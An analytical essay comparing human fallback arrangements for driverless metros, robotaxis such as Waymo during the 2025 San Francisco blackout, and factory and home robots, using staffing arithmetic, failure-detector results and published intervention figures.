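Distance is the bigger problem for the fallback. Suppose staff can drive to a stopped train at 60 km/h. With a ten-minute target, each person covers 10 km of line in either direction, so a 1,000 km line needs 50 people on duty at all hours. Metros need six to ten employees to fill each position, so the line would need 300 to 500 employees. A one-hour target needs only nine people on duty, or 54 to 90 employees, but passengers could wait up to an hour.

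The mining company Rio Tinto has run ore trains without drivers since 2018 on its own railway in the Pilbara, a remote part of Western Australia. Controllers supervise the system, called AutoHaul, from Perth, about 1,500 km away. Rio Tinto owns the track, trains and cargo, so it can decide on its own who may restart a train. Roads cross the line, but few people live near it. When a train stops, the ore can wait, and there are no passengers who might get impatient and open a door.

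Help is still slow to arrive. The trains are about 2.4 km long, so a technician inspecting a whole train needs about half an hour just to walk its length. AutoHaul is good evidence that the arrangement can work over long distances for freight, but weak evidence about passenger trains.

On ordinary railways, planners need to know what drivers do when something goes wrong. Emil Jansson and colleagues in Sweden used the written descriptions in delay logs to study which of a main-line driver's tasks would be hard to replace. Delay logs are probably a better guide than interviews with drivers, but, like Helsinki's incident log, they miss hazards that a driver deals with in time.

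Remote driving is one way to avoid sending somebody to the train. Europe's Rail issued its 47 use cases in December 2023 and revised them early in 2024. They mainly concern freight trains, and largely cover situations that would otherwise leave a train blocking the track.

Much of the document is about who has control. A train must first register with a remote supervision centre, and the remote driver must log on to it. The document has separate procedures for taking over from a driver on board, from another remote driver and from the automation, and for checking that the remote driver is still responding. A remote driver's involvement can range from watching a train to controlling it fully.

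These rules address the kind of confusion that caused the Kuala Lumpur collision. The risk is greater on a main line, because the train company and the track owner are usually separate organisations, and Europe's Rail expects that some failures will need both to respond. So far the use cases are a basis for a prototype, and nobody has shown that the handovers work under pressure.

Remote driving cannot help a train that has lost its radio link. This matters more here than on a metro because no attendant is nearby.

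### Advice or control

Robotaxi companies distinguish between remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the car information or approval, and remote driving, in which that person controls its movement. The best account of how they use each comes from letters that seven companies sent to the US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes Aurora's driverless trucks, which specialists can advise but cannot steer or brake. A truck requests help when it meets something like an unusual road closure, and it acts on the specialist's suggestion only if its software can find a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, the truck should pull off the road by itself.

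Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, works in a similar way. According to its letter to Markey, its agents do not watch particular cars. Each request goes to a free agent with the right certificate, and the exchange usually takes seconds. Most of the time the car resolves the problem before the agent answers. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

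Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take over only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph (about 16 km/h). Some metros set a similar limit for staff driving trains without automatic protection.

Link delays matter more for remote driving than for remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the letters by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about four metres in that time at 30 mph, and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and the command to go back, so the two delays add up. No federal standard limits these delays.

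If remote staff only give advice, safety depends on the car rejecting bad advice. All seven companies said their cars would. But the senator's office, citing the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

Metros have a stronger safeguard in their separate protection system. In a robotaxi, the software that drives the car also checks the advice, so if it has misread the scene, it may accept a suggestion based on the same mistake.

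### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, compared with five to eight trains per person in the control rooms of Copenhagen and Paris. About half the agents work in the Philippines. By October the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026), so the ratio may have risen.

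Human Progress' commentary *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats these figures as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It also reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule.

As on a metro, a ratio doesn't show how much help each vehicle needs. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so for every hour that an agent is on duty they drive

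4,000,000 miles ÷ 168 hours ÷ 70 agents ≈ 340 miles.

An agent who took 30 seconds per answer and never paused could give 120 answers an hour, or one for every three miles driven. The real rate must be lower, but the published figures are consistent with anything from one answer every few miles to one every few hundred miles.

All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their remote staff step in. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen, but gives no numbers. Motional, another robotaxi developer, says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows that its cars have improved at passing obstacles compared with other difficulties, but not that they need help less often.

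France publishes manual takeovers on its metros, but nobody outside the robotaxi companies can check whether interventions are rare.

Operators have a strong reason to keep these teams small. The driver accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi ride, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), and a robotaxi company has to pay for control centres and extra maintenance out of that saving.

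Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people or makes fewer cars available. This seems better than a fixed ratio of cars to staff, because the number of cars depends on how much help they need that day.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits for the answer before going.

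Waymo (2026) explained to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's robotaxi regulators, what happened when many cars did this at once. The city's account is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency also filed for the police, fire and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event | Account |
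|---|---|---|
| From 12.00 pm | Some signals are dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | City |
| About 3.00 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5.00 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down | Waymo |
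| 5.28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance | City |
| 5.32 pm | City sends robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area of a fire | City |
| 5.53 pm | Dispatcher is still on hold about a car blocking a fire crew | City |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6.00 to 8.00 pm | City receives the most reports about robotaxis | City |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, an average of almost twice per car. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Somebody had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at most 64. Waymo says the count includes ordinary traffic delays, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day (*Autonomously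 navigating the real world*, 2025).

The driving software therefore worked most of the time, and the fallback was the weak point. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. In December, many cars sent these requests at once. If about 70 agents were on duty then too, there was one for every 12 cars in the blackout area, and they also had to help cars in other cities.

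The power cut left cars needing help and also made that help harder to get. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. Mobile networks also failed during the outage, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have lost contact with the agents altogether.

#### The emergency line

The city had trouble reaching Waymo too. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency crews. They spent 156 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a bulletin from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

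There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo and the city still differ over how much harm the stopped cars did. Waymo's representative told the regulator in January that the cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Waymo's later filing mentioned two cars that emergency crews had moved, but the city had records of at least four. The city counted 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks the true number is higher because its staff were too busy to report everything. Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, and the large majority had nothing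 to do with robotaxis.

### A stopped car and a stopped train

A stopped robotaxi is unlikely to hit anything, but other vehicles can still hit it. When a metro train stops, the protection system holds the train behind, whereas a stopped car relies on other drivers noticing it. A driver approaching at 65 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at six metres per second squared needs about 115 metres to stop. At 30 mph the distance is about 35 metres.

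A stalled train mainly delays passengers on its own line, whereas a car stopped in a junction can hold up buses and ambulances on both streets. In seven of the 42 incidents in San Francisco, cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials saw video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

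Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis blocked one another. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote agents handle each car separately. Metro controllers, by contrast, can see and manage the whole line.

Some places are dangerous to stop in. In November 2026, a Waymo car stopped on light-rail tracks in San Diego just as the barriers came down. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian report based on local television, says that the two passengers got out and the empty car then reversed through a barrier. Nobody was hurt. Breaking the barrier was probably better than staying on the tracks. A metro train can also stop in a dangerous place, such as a smoke-filled tunnel, but no other traffic will run into it there.

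Companies know that stopping in a lane is a poor safe state, so they design a car to pull over when it loses contact with remote staff. Pulling over requires a free space and a safe way to reach it. In the blackout, some cars waiting for confirmation stayed at junctions.

Passengers are also less protected on the road. Waymo asks riders in a car that cannot proceed to stay seated with their seatbelts on, but lets them leave. They may then step into moving traffic, whereas metro staff stop the other trains before an evacuation.

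A robotaxi that stopped as readily as a metro train would create new dangers, so its software has to be better at deciding when and where to stop.

### Help at the roadside

A metro sends an attendant who knows the train, but in San Francisco the first person to reach a stopped robotaxi is often a firefighter. The firefighter first tries hand signals, then talks to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that the firefighter can drive the car away. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. At the city hearing, Waymo and the city agreed that they rely too much on emergency crews to remove the cars.

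Driving a car away by hand may also become harder. Federal regulators have approved some robotaxis without steering wheels, and brake pedals could be removed next, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Tesla's Cybercab has neither a wheel nor pedals. Driverless metro trains kept a console for staff, and without some equivalent, a car that lost its link might need a tow truck.

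California has passed a law, SB 1246, that requires something closer to a metro's roving staff. From July 2028, companies must have local technicians to deal with crashes and blocked streets, and must tell cities where their cars are during a widespread failure. They risk fines if a car obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes. Anyone who drives the cars remotely must be based in the United States and hold an American driving licence, but staff who only give advice are exempt. Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, requiring licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

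California's motor vehicle department has yet to set the response times. Thirty minutes is three times Copenhagen's target for reaching a train, and far too long for a fire engine to wait. Technicians may also have to drive through jams that the stopped cars helped to cause. Ten technicians would need more than three hours to retrieve 64 cars at half an hour each.

### Can roads meet the conditions?

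One view is that robotaxi companies can meet the conditions with better engineering and planning. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. A company can hire more agents and staff its emergency line separately so that a surge of requests from cars does not delay the fire brigade.

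Waymo's fixes support this view. Waymo now receives an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the missing information and reduces requests. One decision then replaces hundreds, as it does when metro controllers restart many trains together. This should work well in the next blackout, though Waymo has published no test of it.

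Waymo also says its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million miles. The figure is the company's own, but it suggests the cars usually drive well and the fallback needs more attention.

The other view is that the metro's arrangement works because of the track, and that open roads will keep producing situations nobody has planned for. Events in 2026 support this view. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but later had to pause service in Atlanta when a car drove into a flooded street there. On 18 November it paused service in San Francisco after cars stopped at flooded junctions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

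The same week, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, partly because one had tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company then recalled its cars again over closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct the traffic. Marking a region as blacked out doesn't help in any of these situations. On a metro, nobody has to direct trains with hand signals, because controllers can hold them through the signalling.

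The first view fits the conditions that depend on people, such as trained help and clear authority, and the second fits the surroundings and the safe state. The hotline failed and the backlog built up because of poor planning, and the calls in June 2025 had already exposed part of the problem. But more staff would not protect a car that has stopped in a traffic lane.

Companies can partly make up for the lack of a fenced track by choosing where and when to drive. Waymo did this when it stopped driving on freeways and paused service during the floods. These limits make the service less useful, and cars already on the road still have to return to their depots. During the blackout, the city received the most reports after Waymo had suspended its service.

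Growth in the number of cars will make the problem harder. The world had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, and the IEA cites estimates of 700,000 to 3 million for 2035. Even at the lower figure, the total number of stops would rise almost ninetyfold unless each car stopped less often.

Regular figures for stops per mile, sorted by cause, would help to show whether better engineering is enough or the closed track matters more. If engineering is enough, stops caused by dark signals and floods should disappear and the total rate should fall. If the track matters more, new causes should replace the old ones. San Francisco has asked the regulator to make data on stops public. Waymo released its blackout figures as an exception and still claims confidentiality for its regular reports.

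## Could it work for general-purpose robots?

Human fallback would probably work for general-purpose robots in factories and warehouses, but not yet in private homes. A factory can keep the public away from a robot and has technicians on shift, much as a metro has a closed track and roving attendants. A home has neither, and a home robot that walks on two legs can't simply stop and switch off as a train does.

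Four of the conditions that the metro's fallback depends on change most when a machine walks around and handles objects: a safe state, faults that raise an alarm, rare interventions and trained help within reach.

### Stopping without falling over

A train with its brakes on stays where it is even if the power fails, and so do most wheeled machines. Driverless warehouse trucks and delivery robots stay upright without power, though a delivery robot may block a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement, where the nearest person able to move it is a passer-by. A two-legged robot would fall over without power, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance.

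Once the motors stop, it falls too fast for anyone to help. Suppose the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor and it is leaning by one degree when the corrections end. If it topples like a stiff pole,

lean after t seconds ≈ starting lean × cosh(t ÷ √(h ÷ g)),

where h is the height of the centre of mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. After one second the lean is about 14 degrees, and the robot is on the floor within about two. A remote operator would have to see the lean on video, understand it and send a command back in that time. A 30-kilogram robot could land with about 265 joules of energy, as much as a 13.5-kilogram weight dropped from two metres.

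Designers can give the robot a gentler way to stop. Machinery standards distinguish a Category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, from a Category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. In March 2025 the American company Agility Robotics added a Category 1 stop to Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, along with a dedicated safety computer and emergency-stop buttons. A walking robot could presumably crouch before the power is cut. But a controlled stop needs working motors and a charged battery, and either may have failed.

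How a robot can safely stop depends as much on what it is holding as on its balance. If its arm goes limp while holding a pan of hot oil, it drops the pan. If the arm locks, it may trap somebody's hand. A robot steadying a frail person on the stairs cannot safely stop until that person has hold of something else. Train designers could settle on one response to nearly every doubt, but a household robot needs several and must know what it is holding to choose between them.

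Some makers avoid part of this problem by limiting what their robots do. The Norwegian-American company 1X sells a home robot called NEO, which cannot pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy, according to its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Others exclude homes. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) describe its four-legged robot as "not intended for in-home use or use near children", unless its documentation provides otherwise. Such limits partly replace a metro's fence by reducing what can go wrong.

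### The standard for robots that balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that would become unstable without power, including those on legs and those that balance on wheels. According to its proposal, these machines were already at work in industry, but ISO had no standard, published or in preparation, that dealt with their hazards. Novanta, a components supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. By June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, which still has to go through a public enquiry and final approval before publication.

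Even when ISO finishes it, the standard will not cover homes, because it applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A walking robot that usually steers itself but sometimes hands over to a remote person would be hard to classify under that rule, although the British metro guidance covers automatic running and manual driving together.

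Household robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, from 2014. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft revision, covers service robots in private and commercial settings. The enquiry on the draft closed in November 2024, but in April 2026 a standards catalogue still listed the revision as unpublished. For now, a company that wants to sell a walking robot to families has to define much of the robot's safe state itself.

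### Faults that raise no alarm

Many new robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model always produces a next movement, even if the last one failed. If it misjudges where the table ends, it may release a glass over the edge and carry on to the next chore. This is the same kind of fault as Yokohama's broken wire, because all the signals look normal.

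Researchers have therefore been building separate detectors that monitor the model while it works. In *SAFE* (2025), the detector gives each moment of a task a failure score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the same basic scheme. Researchers set the threshold by applying conformal prediction, a statistical method, to runs in which the robot succeeded.

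The simplest version of the method only requires ranking scores. Suppose a robot completes 99 test runs successfully and the researchers note the highest failure score in each. To keep the chance of a false alarm on a new successful run to at most 5%, they set the threshold at the 95th-lowest score, which four runs exceeded. *SAFE* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* use a threshold that varies during the task, since some stages normally produce higher scores than others.

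The guarantee has two gaps that matter in a home. It limits false alarms but not missed failures, and it depends on new runs resembling the test runs. In *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, the threshold comes from successful runs of tasks the detector has already seen. Runs in a home kitchen, with different lighting, clutter and pets, may not resemble them.

A robot that does 20 chores a day would raise about one false alarm a day if the 5% limit held exactly. As it gets better at its work, a larger share of its alarms will be false. The illustrative figures below assume 1,000 chores and a detector that catches 80% of failures.

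| | Robot fails 10% of chores | Robot fails 1% of chores |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | 45 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 36% | 86% |

On a metro, a false alarm usually causes only some delay, but a robot that stops while pouring tea or holding someone's arm may cause harm by stopping. For this reason, *RESCUE* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a detector together with the interventions it triggers, since predicting failures accurately is not enough. That seems right, and it would also be a fair way to judge a metro's obstacle sensors.

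#### How the detectors have done

One difficulty is timing, because an alarm that sounds after a robot has dropped a glass is too late to save it. *FailureSpot* describes a detector meant to raise the alarm at the moment a failure begins, and plots its accuracy against how early it responds. Two of the three robot models tested plan 10 or 50 movements at a time and carry out the first five before they receive new pictures, so a mistake can continue for several movements in the meantime.

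*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combined two detectors and raised an alarm if either one did. It tested this with two models on six real-world tasks, including stacking, a long kitchen task and one that depended on spoken or written instructions. Combining detectors should catch more failures, but it can also raise more false alarms. Two detectors that each give false alarms in 5% of successful runs could together give them in up to 10%, unless the researchers adjust the thresholds.

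The clearest published figures are on diagnosing failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's internal activity to detect failures and classify them by type. The researchers trained it with three ways of labelling failures, so each result is a range.

| Test | Correct type named | Guessing |
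|---|---|---|
| Simulation, tasks seen before | 28–39% | 14% |
| Simulation, new tasks | 19–26% | 14% |
| Real robot, tasks seen before | 54–57% | 20% |
| Real robot, new tasks | 13–22% | 20% |

On a real robot doing a new task, the detector was no better than guessing at identifying the type of problem. Offering three possible types instead of one helped little, because the right one was among them in 58% to 70% of cases, compared with 60% for guessing. These results suggest that a person who answers an alarm will often have to work out the cause alone, though they don't show that the alarms themselves were wrong. The British metro rules require someone to record a cause after an obstacle stop before the train can restart.

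### Robots and trains in the same units

French metro staff take over a driverless train at most 14 times per million kilometres. At 40 km/h, the average speed on Paris's Line 14, that is

14 × 40 = 560 takeovers per million hours, or one every 1,800 hours or so.

No robot maker appears to have published a comparable number for machines at work. The nearest is a target of zero interventions per shift, which the robot maker Figure set for a humanoid that loaded sheet metal for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* defines an intervention as any time a person had to pause or reset the robot. The company doesn't say how many there were, but it mentions learning from "every intervention logged", so there were evidently some.

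BMW Group confirms the scale of the trial, which was about 1,250 operating hours in ten-hour shifts and more than 90,000 parts. Even a perfect record would not have shown that the robot was as reliable as a train. After 1,250 hours without an intervention, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit of the true rate at

3 ÷ 1,250 = one every 417 hours (with 95% confidence).

The robot would have to run for about 5,400 hours without a single intervention to show a rate as low as the metros'. If it needed one reset per shift, its rate would be about 180 times the metro ceiling. That comparison is a little harsh, because Figure's definition includes resets, which the French count of takeovers leaves out.

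The way a target is defined can also leave human work uncounted. Figure wanted the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles. With about 240 cycles in a shift, the robot could fail in two of them and still meet that target. The shift would also count as free of interventions if a worker straightened the parts without pausing the robot.

Agility's robot Digit has worked long enough to settle the question. *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* (da Costa) cites company figures of more than 65,000 hours at nine facilities. At the metro ceiling, that would mean about 36 takeovers. Customers would learn more from the actual number of takeovers, if Agility published it, than from the hours.

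Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss start-up, claims 98% reliability for a two-armed factory machine on a cable-handling task, where a customer's goal was 90%. If that means the share of attempts that succeed, and each attempt takes a minute, the machine fails about once every 50 minutes, though it may correct some failures by trying again. That failure rate may be acceptable in a factory, but it is about 2,000 times the rate at which a metro train needs a driver.

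### NEO and its remote experts

NEO, a home robot made by 1X, is a useful test because 1X sells the human fallback as part of the product. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. The product page, *NEO*, describes a robot that works by itself by default. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a company "Expert" to guide it remotely. Owners can also control it themselves from anywhere with an app and a virtual-reality headset. 1X planned the first deliveries to American homes for 2026 and to other countries from 2027.

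*Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes how a session works. The expert, an employee in the United States, can connect only after the owner has arranged a time and let them in by voice or phone. While the expert is connected, the lights at the robot's ears change colour. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms the robot may not enter.

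This arrangement protects privacy, which few people would want to give up. But NEO's expert has to wait for an invitation, whereas a metro controller sees the relevant camera as soon as an alarm sounds. Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* reports an interview in which Børnich described something closer to a control room, with an operator stepping in whenever the software fails. He also expects that remote operation will never disappear. The two accounts may be consistent if owners can approve a session on the spot, but a robot that fails in an empty house would still have to wait.

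Having a remote human operator doesn't guarantee that a robot will keep its balance either. In an early press demonstration, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person with a headset was controlling it the whole time, according to SMARTmania.

An expert in a headset can drive only one robot at a time. If each robot needs an hour of expert help a week, and the sessions fall within 50 daytime hours, one expert on duty can serve 50 robots, slightly more than the 43 cars per agent at Waymo. If a faulty software update stopped 1,000 robots at once, 20 experts would need 50 rounds of 20-minute sessions, and the last household would wait almost 17 hours.

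#### Who plays the roving attendant?

If NEO falls and can't get up, someone has to lift the 30-kilogram robot. *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Promises Help With Household Chores* (Jungco, 2025) reports that 1X has a service team that visits homes for maintenance and diagnostics. This is the closest equivalent to a metro steward, but it sounds more like a washing-machine repair service than a ten-minute response. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) set no response time. They cap the company's liability at the $200 deposit and leave the warranty and other conditions to documents that customers receive when they are invited to buy. Customers who want to know who would come, and how fast, would need to check those documents.

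A proper attendant service would need many robots close together. Keeping one technician on call at all hours takes six to ten employees, on the metro figures. If eight employees cost $60,000 a year each, the bill is $480,000, and a subscription brings in about $6,000. With a tenth of that income to spend on visits, the company would need

480,000 ÷ 600 = 800 robots

within reach of each technician. If each of them needed a one-hour visit every month, that would be 9,600 hours of work a year, more than there are hours in a year. The robots would have to be both numerous and reliable. Worldwide, only a low number of thousands of humanoids were actually working in October 2026, according to an estimate by the founder of the robotics firm LinkerBot in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), so few cities can have anything like that density.

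In practice the owner is the attendant, without training and often not at home.

### A dropped glass

Suppose that NEO is clearing the table, drops a glass and stops. 1X's finger sensors can detect an object starting to slip, so that the hand can tighten its grip, according to Al Bayan's *بأوتار صناعية.. «1X» تطور يداً روبوتية تنافس حركة الإنسان*, a report in an Emirati newspaper. This time the grip fails. The metro's recovery steps would go roughly like this:

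| Metro step | In the kitchen | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | The robot stops its chore and keeps balancing | Yes, while the battery lasts |
| Alarm and camera view | The owner gets a message; an expert can look once the owner agrees | Only if the owner answers |
| Diagnosis | The cameras show the floor from about adult eye height | Partly, as clear glass is hard to see |
| Remote reset | Someone confirms that the floor is safe | No, there is glass on it |
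| Slow running | The robot backs away and sits down | Perhaps, if it avoids the pieces |
| Manual takeover | An expert drives the robot, which can't pick up sharp things | No |
| Rescue | The owner comes with a broom | If the owner is at home and able |
| Evacuation | Someone keeps children and pets out | Same as above |

The pattern fails at manual takeover, which on a metro puts a trained person at the train. In the kitchen, the remote expert can't clear up the glass, and the owner, who could, may be at work. A reset fails for the same reason, since nobody can honestly record that the floor is safe.

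NEO can't wait indefinitely, because its battery lasts about four hours. If it drops the glass at half charge and stands there using power at its usual rate, it will go limp and fall after about two hours, possibly onto the broken glass. Sitting down early would therefore be a better safe state than standing still, and designers can build it in.

#### What would repair it

A closed kitchen door would help more than NEO's forbidden rooms, which only keep the robot out of certain places. Like a metro's fence, the door would also keep people away from the machine. An owner could run the robot only when the kitchen is empty, but it would then have to wait while the family is at home.

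Another fix is an independent limiter, the robot's version of automatic train protection. A separate safety computer would cap the speed and force of the arms, whatever commands the learned controller sent. 1X lists a top hand speed of eight metres per second, at which a one-kilogram object carries 32 joules of kinetic energy. At a quarter of a metre per second, the cap that industrial robot standards set for manual operation at reduced speed, the same object carries 0.03 joules.

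A walking robot may have to swing its arms fast to avoid falling, so a strict speed cap could cause the accident it was meant to make less harmful. The limiter also can't distinguish a cup of cold water from one of boiling water, whereas a train's protection system needs little more than positions and speeds. Light, yielding arms, which both 1X and Embodied AI use, get around the first problem because they do less damage even when the software is wrong, but they don't reduce the danger from boiling water.

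Neither repair gets the floor swept. That takes a person in the home or a robot that can handle glass safely. The family could also avoid the problem by giving the robot plastic cups.

### The case for factories and warehouses

The metro precedent applies best where one organisation controls the site, as in a factory. The organisation can fence the robot's work area, train everyone who enters and decide who may restart the machine. Technicians already work there in shifts, so local help adds little cost, whereas providing it to scattered homes would be prohibitively expensive. A second robot could also drag a failed one aside, as a rescue train does.

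Factories can also fall back on manual work in a way that metros can't. If a robot that loads sheet metal stops, a worker can load the metal by hand, as workers did before the robot arrived, but metro staff can't carry passengers from a tunnel to the next station. Manual work is only a remedy if someone nearby can still do the job at speed. At Spartanburg the robot had 84 seconds per cycle, so a ten-minute search for a spare worker would have taken up about seven cycles.

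Some companies are also avoiding the balance problem by using wheels. BMW Group is testing a wheeled humanoid in Leipzig for work on batteries and components. Embodied AI chose wheels for AIR, its new factory robot, because factory floors are flat. A human operator controls AIR at the start of each job, and the software takes over as it learns, typically within a month, while the operator stays on hand. Copenhagen's metro did much the same in 2002, when stewards rode on the trains until failures became rare.

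It is uncertain whether the operator can ever leave. If every robot needs someone standing by, the factory has the same staffing problem as a metro with a driver on each train. There is little commercial evidence so far. Nexithon Technologies, working from Agility's filings, found three robots at Agility's main customer and $174,362 in revenue for the first half of 2026. When Agility announced the safety features in 2025, it still described people and Digit working side by side as something for "one day". A warehouse that keeps people and robots apart is more like a metro, and is probably the better place to start.

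### The case against homes

A home lacks nearly everything that made the metro's fallback work. Children and visitors come and go, every room is different, and nobody is on duty. Learned controllers do worst on unfamiliar tasks, which are common in a new house. The owner may also reasonably refuse to let a stranger look through the robot's cameras, which would leave the robot with neither remote operators nor on-site staff to help it.

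Defenders of home robots can answer that a home needs less of a fallback. A stopped robot holds up no trains and traps no passengers, and the family can finish the washing-up. People already free their robot vacuum cleaners from under the sofa without a control centre. That is a good argument for a light machine that folds laundry and carries plastic cups. With such a machine, most of the dropped-glass problem is the owner's annoyance at having to sweep up.

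It works much less well as robots take on heavier and more intimate jobs, such as cooking or helping someone out of bed. The people who would gain most include those who live alone and cannot bend down to sweep a floor or lift 30 kilograms. They are also the least able to act as the robot's attendant, so a company selling to them would have to send somebody.
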